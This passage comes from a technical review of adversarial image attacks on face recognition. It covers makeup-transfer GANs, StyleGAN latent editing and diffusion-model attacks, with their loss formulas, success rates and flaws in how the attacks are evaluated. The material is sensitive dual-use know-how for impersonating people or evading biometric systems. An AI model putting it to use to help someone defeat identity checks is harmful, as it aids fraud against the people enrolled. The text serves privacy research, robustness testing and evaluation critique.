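$F$ is the map of the reference's makeup features, $F^{\text{flip}}$ is the same map flipped left to right, and $\otimes$ multiplies position by position. The repair relies on makeup being symmetrical and on shadows and hands being asymmetrical. The generator then applies the makeup to the source's texture map and renders the map back onto the source's three-dimensional shape. When Lyu and colleagues removed the repair module, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) rose from 26.78 to 31.52. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values mean a closer match.

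Lyu and colleagues trained 3DAM-GAN on three recognisers at a time and attacked a fourth. On CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity portraits, impersonation succeeded between 57.0% and 89.4% of the time at a FAR of 1%, depending on the recogniser attacked. At a FAR of 0.1%, success against FaceNet fell from 64.3% to 16.3%. Adv-Makeup did better than 3DAM-GAN against MobileFace, with 70.2% to 57.2%, although Lyu and colleagues say their method outperforms its rivals by a large margin.

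Papers on makeup attacks can report very different success rates for the same attack. Against the recogniser IRSE50 on CelebA-HQ, Lyu and colleagues measured 65.6% for Adv-Makeup, while Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar (2023), in *CLIP2Protect*, measured 22.0% with the same similarity threshold. The two papers chose their target faces differently, which may explain much of the gap. Their results can be used to compare attacks within each paper's table, but not between the two.

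### One photograph as both reference and target

Those methods involve three faces: the source, the makeup reference and an unrelated target. The generator has to take its colours from the reference and move the embedding towards the target. RMT-GAN, from *Recoverable Facial Identity Protection via Adaptive Makeup Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), uses the same photograph as both reference and target. To choose a photograph that suits the source, it compares the positions of 68 facial landmarks, keeps the 20% of candidates whose facial geometry is most similar to the source's, and picks one of them at random.

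In an ablation on the LADN makeup dataset, average impersonation success against unseen recognisers was 56.1% with a fixed target and 88.9% with a chosen one. Some of this gain comes from easier pairs, since before any attack 3.0% of the source images already matched the fixed target and 11.9% matched the chosen one. Subtracting these rates leaves gains of 53.1 and 77.0 points, so choosing the target still seems to help considerably. Subtracting doesn't fully correct for the easier pairs, because pairs that start just below the threshold also need less change to match.

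The improvement helps someone who wants face search to return a wrong name, no matter whose. It is weaker evidence about an impostor who needs to match one particular enrolled person and can't choose somebody with a similar face. The fixed-target results are more relevant to that threat. The privacy user is still directing false matches at a real person, which Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

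RMT-GAN also trains a second network to remove the makeup, so that an authorised system can recognise the photograph again. On CelebA-HQ, MobileFace matched 93.4% of the images with added makeup to the target. After recovery it matched 17.2%, close to the 19.4% measured before the attack. Recovery therefore removed the false matches that the attack had added, but these rates do not measure how many recovered photographs match the person photographed.

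Makeup also limits who can use the method. *PrivacyGAN* (2023) points out that some people would find it unsuitable to publish photographs of themselves in makeup, and that AMT-GAN may produce no protected image if the face is not clearly visible. A person could in principle wear an adversarial design on their skin, but a generated picture doesn't show that the design would still work when worn and photographed.

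### Editing the code behind a photograph

A makeup attack can change only colour and texture. To change age, lighting or head position as well, the attacker needs a generator that can reproduce the source image and then vary it gradually. StyleGAN, a GAN widely used for faces, feeds its latent code into each layer of the generator. Early layers influence broad features such as pose and face shape, and later ones influence colour and fine detail.

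Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, used StyleGAN instead of the older kind of GAN that Song and colleagues had searched. They argued that a small step in the older GAN's latent code could change the picture greatly or make it unrealistic. Their attack adjusts StyleGAN's style settings, its random-detail inputs or both, and sets no limit on the resulting pixel changes. On faces, they attacked a gender classifier, as Song and colleagues had. They also showed how to start from a real photograph by first searching for settings that reproduce it, a step called GAN inversion.

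BoundStyle, from *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to face recognition. It is designed for evasion, has three stages, and puts a budget on the latent code.

1. **Inversion.** An encoder network estimates a latent code $l$ from the source image $x$. Gradient steps then refine $l$ until the generated image $G(l)$ closely resembles $x$.
2. **Generator tuning.** Even a good code usually misses details that make a face recognisable. BoundStyle therefore also adjusts the weights of the generator $G$ slightly, so that it reproduces this person more faithfully and can still edit the face.
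3. **Search.** With the recogniser's gradient, BoundStyle looks for a change $\delta$ to the code that makes the edited face as unlike the enrolled image $x_e$ as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{sim}\big(F(C(G(l+\delta))),\, F(C(x_e))\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \beta$$

$F$ computes the embedding, $C$ crops and aligns the face, and sim is usually cosine similarity. The enrolled image is another photograph of the same person. Because the formula includes $C$, the search accounts for cropping and alignment, which could otherwise weaken the attack.

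The search follows the pattern of PGD, starting from a random $\delta$ within the budget. With $g$ as the gradient of the similarity, each step is:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

If $\delta$ becomes longer than $\beta$, the search shrinks it to length $\beta$. BoundStyle divides the gradient by its largest component instead of taking its sign, so the numbers in the code that most affect the similarity also change the most.

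A pixel budget would be unsuitable for this kind of edit. Turning a head by a few degrees moves the edge of the nose across pixels that previously showed the cheek, and their values may change by 100 grey levels. A budget of 8 levels forbids this but allows faint noise over the whole picture, while a budget large enough for the turn would also allow very heavy noise. A limit on $\delta$, the change to the code, permits large pixel changes if the generator can produce them from a small change of code, and the generator's training keeps the result looking like a face.

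Unlike a small pixel budget, a latent budget does not ensure that the edited face still depicts the same person. Shapira and colleagues could not calculate whether a face edited with $\beta = 2$ would, so they had to examine edited faces and run a user study, in which people recognised the person less often as $\beta$ rose. The scale of $\beta$ is also specific to one generator's latent code, so a budget of 2 in another model could allow a very different amount of change.

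The table gives robust accuracy, the share of same-person pairs still accepted, averaged over seven recognisers. The attack had white-box access, and the threshold gave a FAR of 1%. Shapira and colleagues used 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, both public collections of face photographs.

| Dataset | No attack | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 1.5$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
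| LFW | 99% | 93% | 86% | 74% | 46% |
| VGG-Face | 99% | 81% | 73% | 60% | 37% |

At the smallest budget, most LFW pairs still matched, and the largest drops came where the edits were most visible. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest budget as a stress test rather than a realistic use. Within those limits, the edits transferred well to other recognisers, and noise filters weakened them only slightly.

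### What the search changed

To find out what BoundStyle had done to the faces, Shapira and colleagues collected the changes $\delta$ it had found on LFW at $\beta = 3$ against one recogniser, ResNet. Principal component analysis then gave the directions along which those changes varied most. For each of the first five directions, they looked at the five faces whose edits followed it most strongly:

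| Direction | Visible edit |
|---|---|
| First | Older appearance, thinner hair, more beard |
| Second | Different lighting and nose shape |
| Third | Younger appearance, with smoother skin and softer features |
| Fourth | Different head pose |
| Fifth | Slightly different face width |

The search used only the recogniser's gradient and the latent budget, with no instruction to age a face or turn a head, so the analysis supports the claim that BoundStyle works through visible changes to the face. The descriptions are less certain because they come from looking at a few strongly edited examples. Principal component analysis also ranks directions by how much the edits vary along them, not by how much each one lowers the similarity, so the table doesn't show that ageing is the recogniser's greatest weakness.

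Some of these edits are also fairer tests than others. People age, turn their heads and stand in different light, and a recogniser should tolerate all three. Nose shape and face width help distinguish one person from another, so if an edit changes them enough, rejecting the match may be correct.

Shapira and colleagues built BoundStyle to produce images for adversarial training. They retrained ResNet on a faster version of the attack, which raised its robust accuracy under white-box attack from 39.5% to 50.7% on LFW at $\beta = 3$. This helps operators of face recognition systems, but it weakens latent editing as a privacy tool, because a recogniser trained on such edits can recognise more of the people who use them.

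### Steering the search with text

CLIP2Protect, from 2023, uses inversion and generator tuning too, but it asks the user for a description such as "red lipstick with purple eyeshadows". The description replaces the reference photograph. Shamshad and colleagues interpret it with CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, and compare two directions in that space:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{|\Delta I|\,|\Delta T|}$$

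$\Delta T$ is the direction from the text "face" to the makeup description, and $\Delta I$ is the direction from the source image to the edited one. The loss is lowest when the two directions align. Matching the edited image directly to the description would restyle the whole image.

A second loss brings the embedding closer to a target's and further from the source person's, as TIP-IM does. The third penalises the latent code for moving away from its starting point, whereas BoundStyle's $\beta$ sets a cap. CLIP2Protect also leaves the early layers of the code unchanged, because edits there alter pose, hairstyle and face shape. BoundStyle's search found head pose and face width among its main directions, so CLIP2Protect gives up edits that could help the attack in order to keep the person recognisable.

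The penalty's weight controls how much realism the attack sacrifices. At the largest weight tested, 31.2% of the images succeeded and FID was 11.6. With no penalty, success rose to 93.6% and FID to 43.2. Success varied much less across five makeup descriptions, from 74.1% to 79.2%.

At a FAR of 1%, CLIP2Protect impersonated the target in 64.9% of cases, averaged over four unseen recognisers and two datasets. AMT-GAN reached 52.8% and TIP-IM 50.1%, although TIP-IM ran with a single target instead of its usual choice of several. The lead over TIP-IM was smaller in a search through 500 enrolled people, where CLIP2Protect prevented the right person from being the top match 82.2% of the time and TIP-IM 77.8%.

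CLIP2Protect's advantage in realism is disputed. Shamshad and colleagues reported an FID of 26.6 for CLIP2Protect and 34.4 for AMT-GAN, where lower is better. Liu and colleagues tested both on CelebA-HQ and found the opposite ranking, with 37.1 for CLIP2Protect and 23.2 for AMT-GAN. *Flux-Guard* (2026) describes another latent search that needs no reference photograph, description or other additional information from the user.

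### Inversion error and the limits of the generator

Inversion can produce a face that no longer matches the original person, even before the attack starts. In one example from Shamshad and colleagues, an LFW face reconstructed with an encoder alone scored 62.38 out of 100 against the original on Face++, a commercial recogniser. Tuning the generator raised the score to 98.96. Lyu and colleagues give 69.10 as the provider's recommended threshold, so the first reconstruction would have counted as a successful evasion without any attack.

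A tester measuring evasion should therefore compare the enrolled image with the unedited reconstruction $G(l)$ as well as with the source image. Only the further drop in matches after adding $\delta$ is due to the attack. The problem is smaller for impersonation, because there is no particular reason for a poor reconstruction to resemble the target. In the CLIP2Protect tests, inversion alone raised the average match rate with the target only from 4.6% to 5.7%.

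Good reconstructions take time. Shapira and colleagues spent about nine GPU-days on inversion and generator tuning for a training set of 52,269 image pairs, before any adversarial training. In a timing test, BoundStyle then took 8.3 seconds per image, compared with 0.01 seconds for AdvFaces to add a mask. CLIP2Protect tunes a generator for each photograph, and Shamshad and colleagues list the computation this requires among its limitations.

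Tuning also can't make a GAN equally good at every face. Shamshad and colleagues warn that inversion error can be large for extreme poses and viewpoints, which are common on social media. The search for $\delta$ has the same limitation because it covers only faces the generator can produce. If the search fails, the recogniser may be robust, or a successful edit may exist outside the generator's range.

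## Generating or editing a face with a diffusion model

A GAN attack on a photograph must first search for a latent code that reproduces it. A diffusion attack can avoid that search by starting from the photograph with noise added. Most of these attacks use a latent diffusion model, such as the publicly available image generator Stable Diffusion. An encoder compresses the source image into a latent code $z$, the diffusion model adds noise to that code and removes it, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

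### How much noise to add

The noising formula is the one that Ho and colleagues used for pixels, applied to the code:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

At a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.81, the source image's code has a weight of 0.9 and the noise $\epsilon$ a weight of 0.44. At a later step, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.04, the weights are 0.2 and 0.98. The denoising network fills in what the noise has hidden, and an attacker can influence what it fills in. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) note in *DiffAttack* that too little noise limits how much the face can change, while too much destroys the structure of the source image.

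The formula also shows how strongly the noise level affects the result. If the network's estimate of the noise is $\hat\epsilon$, its estimate of the clean code is

$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} = z + \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon)$$

A perfect estimate would return the source code, and any error, whether accidental or caused by an attack, moves the result away from it. The error is multiplied by 0.48 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.81 and by 4.9 when it is 0.04, so the same error moves the code about ten times as far at the noisier step.

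Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how extra noise affects the makeup attack in *DiffAM*. Raising the number of noising steps from 60 to 100 and then 200 increased FID from 26.1 to 32.5 and then 47.3, and visibly changed facial features. They could use few steps because a diffusion model sets the layout and shape of a face early in denoising and adds fine detail, such as makeup, near the end, so an attack that has to reshape a jaw needs to start from a noisier image.

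DiffAM adds noise to the photograph by running a deterministic denoising process in reverse, so an unmodified network would recover nearly the same photograph. The output differs from the photograph because DiffAM retrains the network for the attack, which slightly changes its predictions at every step, and these changes accumulate.

### Steering the denoising

In *Adv-Diffusion*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) intervene while the diffusion model removes noise, without changing its weights. They argue that people identify a face mainly by regions such as the eyes, nose and mouth, while a recogniser also responds to hair, accessories and background. Their attack separates the two groups with a face-parsing network, then conditions the diffusion model on the first group at every step. The model therefore tends to keep those features and make most of its changes around them.

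Each denoising step has four parts:

1. The network removes some of the noise.
2. From the partly denoised code, it predicts the finished code $\tilde z_0$, which the decoder turns into a face.
3. The surrogate recognisers compute the gradient that would make this face more similar to the target.
4. The attack adds a multiple of that gradient to the partly denoised code.

In symbols, with $F$ as the similarity to the target image $x_r$ and $D$ as the decoder:

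$$\hat z_{t-1} = z_{t-1} + w_t \nabla_{\tilde z_0} F(D(\tilde z_0), x_r)$$

The prediction in the second part is necessary because recognisers learn from clean images and respond unreliably to noisy ones. The weight $w_t$ falls as denoising proceeds, so the attack's gradient has the least weight in the last steps, which settle the fine detail. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed this reduction, success against the recogniser IR152 rose from 53.4% to 71.1%, but FID rose from 15.3 to 62.4. Removing the condition raised success to 59.1% and FID to 55.2. The falling weight and the condition therefore both improve image quality but lower the success rate. The condition encourages the network to keep the central features but does not guarantee that it will, because the attack adds its gradient to the whole code.

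Adding more noise made the attack only slightly more successful. When Liu, Wang and colleagues increased the number of noising steps from 200 to 1,000, the success rate against IR152 rose from 53.9% to 56.6% on FFHQ, a set of high-quality face photographs, while the hair, ears and hats changed more. At 1,000 steps the noise hides almost the entire source image, and the output keeps the face largely because the network receives its central features separately.

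*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses similar pushes but starts from pure noise, so it needs no source image. After each complete run, it also adjusts the starting noise to favour the target. The attacker can also supply a reference image. ScoreAdv then uses a saliency map to select the regions of that image that matter most to the attacked model, and blends them in at every step.

Denoising can also undo an attack. A diffusion model learns to produce ordinary images, so it tends to remove an adversarial signal along with the noise. Some defenders use this effect deliberately and call it purification. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes an attack on the latent code that counters it. The attack learns a replacement for the input the model normally receives when there is no text prompt, and uses the model's internal attention maps to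 preserve the structure of the face. Its protection rate was higher than CLIP2Protect's on three of four unseen recognisers, but lower on FaceNet (87.0% compared with 93.5%).

DiffPrivate (Le and Carlsson, 2025) also optimises the latent code. Shapira and colleagues tested a version that caps the length of the change $\Delta z$, as BoundStyle caps its edit. The table gives robust accuracy in white-box tests, averaged over seven recognisers at a FAR of 1%.

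| Dataset | No attack | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 4 | Length 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99% | 99% | 98% | 74% | 35% |
| VGG-Face | 99% | 74% | 67% | 32% | 16% |

The smallest change had no effect on LFW but caused a 25-point drop on VGG-Face. As with GAN inversion, some of that drop might come from reconstructing the photographs. A tester can check this by setting $\Delta z$ to zero.

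### Retraining the model to apply makeup

DiffAM trains the diffusion model's weights to change how a face recognition system identifies the face. Sun, Yu and colleagues wanted to copy makeup from a reference photograph because a description such as "red lipstick" doesn't specify the shade, shape or intensity. They found that a text prompt could remove makeup more reliably than add a particular style, so they began with removal.

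They fine-tuned one diffusion model on 200 photographs of people wearing makeup, using a directional CLIP loss like CLIP2Protect's. The text direction ran from "face with makeup" to "face without makeup". The result was a bare-faced version $\hat y$ of the reference photograph $y$. With $E$ as CLIP's image encoder, the direction

$$\Delta I_{\text{ref}} = E(y) - E(\hat y)$$

then represents this particular makeup.

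A second diffusion model was fine-tuned on 200 CelebA-HQ faces to move other photographs in that direction. One loss matches the colours in three facial regions to those in the reference, which sets the intensity of the makeup. The attack loss averages the distance from the target over three surrogate models, and further penalties discourage differences from the source image. Without the direction loss, FID rose from 26.1 to 33.7 and the makeup had obvious artefacts.

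Once fine-tuning ends, DiffAM, like AdvFaces, needs no recogniser to process a new photograph. However, its losses contain one makeup reference and one target, so changing either would presumably require new fine-tuning. The choice of makeup made little difference, with success rates between 76.0% and 79.1% across five references. Like Deb and colleagues, Sun and colleagues scored the results against a photograph of the target other than the one used in training.

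### An adapter for each pair of people

Adv-TGD and DiffAttack, both from Ahmadieh and Karimian, train part of a diffusion model anew for every source–target pair. The trained part is an adapter, a small set of weights added to a network whose own weights stay fixed. They use a common type called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two much narrower matrices:

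$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ has 10 columns, and $A$ has 10 rows, the adapter has 20,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

At each training step, the attack adds a fixed level of noise to the source face's code, and the network predicts the clean code in a single step. The decoder turns this code into a face, the surrogate models measure its similarity to both people, and the surrogates' gradients are used to update the adapter. Ahmadieh and Karimian criticise earlier diffusion attacks for iterative optimisation and for retraining on each target. Their adapter reduces the number of trained weights, but the attacker still has to optimise it for each new pair.

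*Adv-TGD* restricts the edit with a mask that covers the main facial features and the regions to which the surrogates respond most strongly. The edited code replaces the original only inside the mask. Late in training, a text loss also pushes the face to match a description of the target's visible features. LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, writes this description from the target's photograph.

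Ablations on CelebA-HQ, against IR152 at a FAR of 1%, suggest that the text matters little, since success was 91.0% with it and 89.8% without it. The mask mattered more, and success fell to 77.5% when it covered only the regions to which the surrogates responded. In another variant, the final blending step preserved fine texture from the source face, and success fell to 31.5%. Much of the attack therefore depends on replacing that texture.

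The design also worked with other diffusion models, reaching 87.5% with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 82.5% with FLUX.1, which has a different architecture. But SSIM fell from 0.979 to 0.759 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the choice of model strongly affects how closely the result resembles the original photograph.

DiffAttack edits the whole image, without the mask or the text. Ahmadieh and Karimian say that this blends the altered face naturally into an unchanged background. But in their ablations of Adv-TGD, they report that a whole-image variant severely distorted the background, though it succeeded 90.5% of the time. These accounts conflict, so a tester who needs an intact background shouldn't rely on the claim about DiffAttack. The two papers also share passages of text, and in one place each uses the other method's name instead of its own. Their similar success rates, 85.9% on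 average for Adv-TGD and 84.9% for DiffAttack, are therefore not independent confirmation.

### What DiffAttack's identity terms reward

DiffAttack trains the adapter on a weighted sum of three terms. For one surrogate, let $f$, $a$ and $b$ be the unit-length embeddings of the attacked image, the source image and the target image, and let $[q]_+ = \max(q, 0)$.

The term for approaching the target stops acting once the similarity reaches the threshold $\tau$:

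$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}} = [\tau - f\cdot b]_+$$

The directional term compares the movement away from the source with the straight line from source to target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dir}} = 1 - \cos(f-a,\; b-a)$$

The source-suppression term penalises any similarity to the source person above a small tolerance $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{src}} = [f\cdot a - m]_+$$

The earlier image of Anna scored 0.46 against Boris and 0.52 against Anna, while their unaltered photographs had a similarity of 0.08. The score against Boris is above the threshold of 0.40, so the recogniser already accepts the image as Boris and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}$ is 0. However, the directional term is still 0.35, and the source-suppression term is 0.22 with an illustrative tolerance of 0.30, so training continues to change the face.

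Unit-length embeddings lie on a sphere, and the straight line from $a$ to $b$ meets that sphere only at its two ends, so the directional term can reach zero only when the attacked image has the same embedding as the target image. Training stops well before that point, but the term keeps moving the attacked image's embedding toward the target's.

AdvFaceGAN's training penalises loss of similarity to the source person, whereas DiffAttack's source-suppression term penalises the similarity itself, even though Ahmadieh and Karimian want the result to look indistinguishable from the source image. Their general definition of the attack limits the difference between the two images, but their stated training loss has no such term. How well the result preserves the source person's appearance therefore depends on the noise level, the diffusion model's fixed weights and the short training of a small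 adapter.

However, Adv-TGD's loss penalises errors in predicting the noise inside the mask. By the formula for $\hat z$ above, such an error is proportional to the distance between the edited code and the source code, so the penalty pulls the face back towards the source.

Other evidence from Adv-TGD makes a claim of identity preservation harder to accept. Ahmadieh and Karimian say that the jawline, eye shape and skin texture become more like the target's during training. When they removed source suppression, success fell from 91.0% to 85.6%, and their comment, "Source identity partially preserved", treats this preservation as a weakness in the attack. They emphasise that DiffAttack's images keep the source's texture, expression and lighting, but a face swap could also keep the expression and lighting.

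None of this proves that people would see someone else. Recognisers and people can disagree, as they do when a faint pixel mask causes a false match, so a low similarity to the source doesn't show whom people would see. Neither does DiffAttack's high SSIM, which compares image structure rather than identity. Only human judgements can show whether the source person is still recognisable. If people see Boris instead, a privacy user has lost the photograph they wanted to share, and a tester has no clear evidence of an error.

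### A perturbation in another space

Ahmadieh and Karimian define their attacked image as

$$x' = D(\mathcal{E}(x) + \delta)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. Apart from those two networks, this is the $x + \delta$ of a pixel attack. DiffPrivate with a length cap follows the same pattern as PGD, and Adv-Diffusion adds a gradient to the code at every step. All three use a generative model to produce the pixels, so they are synthesis attacks, but what they construct is a change to an existing photograph.

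| Method | What the attacker optimises | What holds the result near the source |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-Diffusion | The code, at every denoising step | Central features supplied as a condition, and pushes that weaken |
| DiffAM | Weights of the diffusion model | Few noising steps, and penalties on differences from the source |
| DiffPrivate, capped version | One change to the code | Cap on the length of the change |
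| Adv-TGD | An adapter for one pair | Mask, and a penalty on noise-prediction errors |
| DiffAttack | An adapter for one pair | Noise level and fixed model weights |
| ScoreAdv | The image at every denoising step, and the starting noise | Nothing, unless the attacker supplies a reference image |

The overlap is limited because the decoder only approximates the source photograph, even when $\delta$ is zero. A defender who subtracts an estimated pixel mask can't recover details that the encoder has discarded.

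Editing a latent code can also produce changes that aren't visible. Stable Diffusion's code is a grid in which each position corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so it retains much more local detail than a code that controls features of the whole face. This may help explain why Shapira and colleagues found imperceptible pixel noise in DiffPrivate's images alongside the visible edits. To classify such an attack, a tester needs to examine both the finished images and the space in which the attacker searched.

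### Computing time

Diffusion attacks are slow because they run a large network many times, and most also run an optimisation for each photograph. *DiffProtect* (2023), an early attack built on a pretrained diffusion autoencoder, listed slow generation as a drawback. Shapira and colleagues timed 100 runs each of DiffPrivate and BoundStyle on the same GPU, and the averages were 79.1 and 8.3 seconds per image.

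BoundStyle's reported time probably excludes inversion and generator tuning. Its search alone takes about six seconds, while those two steps took about 15 seconds per image for the training set, on a different GPU. Including them would bring the total to roughly 23 seconds and reduce BoundStyle's speed advantage from about nine times to between three and four. A user who attacks the same photograph repeatedly can save the inverted code and spend this extra time only once.

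DiffPrivate had almost no effect when it and BoundStyle were each given six seconds per image. The recogniser ResNet still accepted 98.6% of the LFW pairs, even though Shapira and colleagues had removed the cap on how much DiffPrivate could change the code. BoundStyle lowered that share to between 50.9% and 85.2%, depending on its budget.

*Adv-TGD* took 98.1 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU. A simpler mask cut the time to 36.7 seconds and lowered the success rate from 91.0% to 89.5%. These timings may be unreliable, because the simpler mask reportedly changed only the final blending step, which is unlikely to account for a saving of more than 60 seconds.

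A trained perturbation generator needs one pass through a much smaller network. At the reported speeds, which were measured on different hardware, 1,000 photographs would take AdvFaces ten seconds, AdvFaceGAN about four minutes, DiffPrivate 22 hours and Adv-TGD 27 hours. With its training time included, AdvFaceGAN would be faster overall than DiffPrivate after about 6,000 photographs.

A slow attack is practical for a test on a few hundred photographs, but adversarial training needs far more images. Attacking each of the 52,269 pairs in Shapira and colleagues' training set once with DiffPrivate would take about 48 GPU-days, and their training makes eight passes through that set. With the faster version of BoundStyle, training finished within four days on eight GPUs.

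## Setting the threshold, the image pairs and the input pipeline

Many of the success rates quoted so far for makeup and diffusion attacks come from variants of one benchmark. Ahmadieh and Karimian used a typical version to test DiffAttack. They took 1,000 photographs of different people from CelebA-HQ and 1,000 from FFHQ, and split each set into five groups of 200 source–target pairs. They used four recognisers, IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace, and attacked each one using the other three as surrogates. Each threshold should give a FAR of 0.01.

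For $N$ pairs, with $x'_i$ as an attacked image, $y_i$ as its target image, $f$ as the recogniser's embedding and $\tau$ as the threshold, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(f(x'_i), f(y_i)) > \tau\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the recogniser accepts the pair and 0 otherwise.

A sample of a thousand sources is less informative when they are paired with only a handful of targets. If a recogniser places one target's embedding close to many other people's, that face affects a large share of the pairs.

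Some of DiffAttack's figures also need explaining. It reports a rate of 95.03%, but any rate over exactly 1,000 pairs is a multiple of 0.1%, so it must have scored a different number of pairs or averaged several runs. It also reports 62.63% success against FaceNet on both datasets, which is an unlikely coincidence for two separate sets of photographs.

### How a stricter threshold changes the result

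Lyu and colleagues' results against FaceNet showed that a stricter FAR makes impersonation harder. It also makes evasion easier. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) measured the effect on evasion by scoring the same CelebA-HQ photographs, attacked with MI-FGSM, at three thresholds. The success rate was 43.5% at a FAR of 10%, 52.3% at 5% and 74.7% at 1%. Reporting privacy tools and impersonation attacks at the same 1% FAR therefore doesn't make the tests equally hard, because privacy tools are tested harder by a loose threshold and impersonation by a strict one.

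Strict thresholds also need far more data. Parlayıcı and colleagues set their threshold using 500 unaltered photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. At the one-in-a-million rate that NIST reports, those pairs would produce about 0.12 false acceptances on average, too few to set a threshold.

### Checking the pairs before the attack

If the threshold is right and the pairs are typical, about 1% of them should match before anyone attacks them. Ahmadieh and Karimian include this check in their results:

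| Unaltered pairs accepted | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 3.20% | 2.20% | 2.10% | 4.90% |
| CelebA-HQ | 2.10% | 5.61% | 0.80% | 13.60% |

Only one of the eight rates is below 1%. With 1,000 independent pairs, chance alone would seldom push the rate above about 1.6%, so MobileFace's 13.60% must have another cause. One or two of the targets may resemble many of the sources. The threshold may also come from more varied photographs, in which strangers look less alike than in posed celebrity portraits, or from images that were cropped differently.

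Pairs that matched from the start inflate the success rate. Suppose that a share $c$ of the pairs matched before the attack and a share $s$ matched after it. If every pair that matched at first still matches, the success rate among the remaining pairs is

$$s' = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

For DiffAttack against MobileFace on CelebA-HQ, the corrected success rate is (95.03 − 13.60) / 86.40, or 94.2%. For TI-DIM, a gradient attack that adds pixel noise, the rate falls from 51.25% to 43.6%. The correction lowers the stronger attack's rate by less than one point and the weaker one's by almost eight, so the gap between them widens from 43.8 to 50.7 points.

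The assumption matters more for TI-DIM. If the attack broke some of the original matches, more of its successes came from pairs the recogniser had originally rejected, so 43.6% is a lower bound. The upper bound is 51.25 / 86.40, or 59.3%. Only the results for individual pairs can narrow this range.

The correction also leaves the threshold unchanged. A threshold that is too low accepts unaltered images of two different people as a match, and it also makes it easier for every attacked pair to pass. A tester who finds a clean-pair rate of 13.60% should reset the threshold and score the images again.

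### Four thresholds copied since 2021

Parlayıcı and colleagues checked how thirteen methods from 2021 to 2026 calculated their results. They read the evaluation code where it was public, and otherwise relied on the attack code or the paper. Ten methods used the same four thresholds, one for each recogniser. The earliest copy they could date was in the code of Adv-Makeup, from July 2021. AMT-GAN took the thresholds from there, and the same values, to six decimal places, appear in later code such as that of CLIP2Protect, DiffAM and Adv-Diffusion. None of the papers explains how the thresholds were calculated.

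Adv-Makeup scored photographs that were already aligned. Most of the later methods feed the recogniser a whole photograph, shrunk to its input size. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured what the old thresholds do in each case, using 500 unaltered FFHQ photographs:

| Recogniser | Copied threshold | Threshold for a 1% FAR, aligned crops | Threshold for a 1% FAR, whole photographs | FAR of the copied threshold, aligned crops | FAR of the copied threshold, whole photographs |
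|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

Whole photographs of two strangers share framing and background, which makes their embeddings more alike, so the threshold has to be higher. FFHQ doesn't record who is in each picture, so Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated the measurement on CelebA-HQ with one photograph per named person. There the copied thresholds accepted 1.5% to 8.9% of strangers on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops.

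This may explain much of the 13.60%. Ahmadieh and Karimian say their threshold setting follows Adv-Diffusion and Adv-CPG, which both use the copied numbers. MobileFace is also the recogniser whose copied threshold is furthest from the right value on whole photographs. The small number of targets could explain the rest.

A threshold that is too low turns some failed impersonations into successes and some successful evasions into failures. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the released code of AMT-GAN and DiffAM and scored the results on whole photographs. With thresholds that actually gave a 1% FAR, impersonation success fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. But the 31.6% is far below the 75.79% in DiffAM's own paper, and they could not explain most of the difference. Their result shows how much the threshold can matter, but it doesn't justify simply halving the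 published rates.

Papers that state the same settings can still report different results. The Adv-CPG and DiffAM papers both test AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ with the four copied thresholds, but one reports a success rate of 77.0% against IRSE50 and the other reports 53.3%. Neither paper documents the choice that causes the difference.

The same threshold can also give different FARs on different datasets. Shapira and colleagues set their threshold for a 1% FAR on unaltered LFW pairs and describe no separate threshold for VGG-Face, so the FAR on VGG-Face could be higher or lower than 1%.

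### What the recogniser receives

Of the thirteen methods, only TIP-IM detected and aligned the face when measuring success. Seven used the whole image, four cropped it to the face detector's bounding box, and the input for one is undocumented. The 2025 attack designed to weaken diffusion purification used the box for impersonation and the whole photograph for evasion, so its two sets of results are not comparable.

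Deployed recognisers normally detect, align and crop faces. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore scored the same finished evasion images with and without these steps, using a separate 1% threshold for each kind of input. The table gives the average over the four recognisers on FFHQ.

| Evasion attack | Success on whole photographs | Success on aligned crops |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% |
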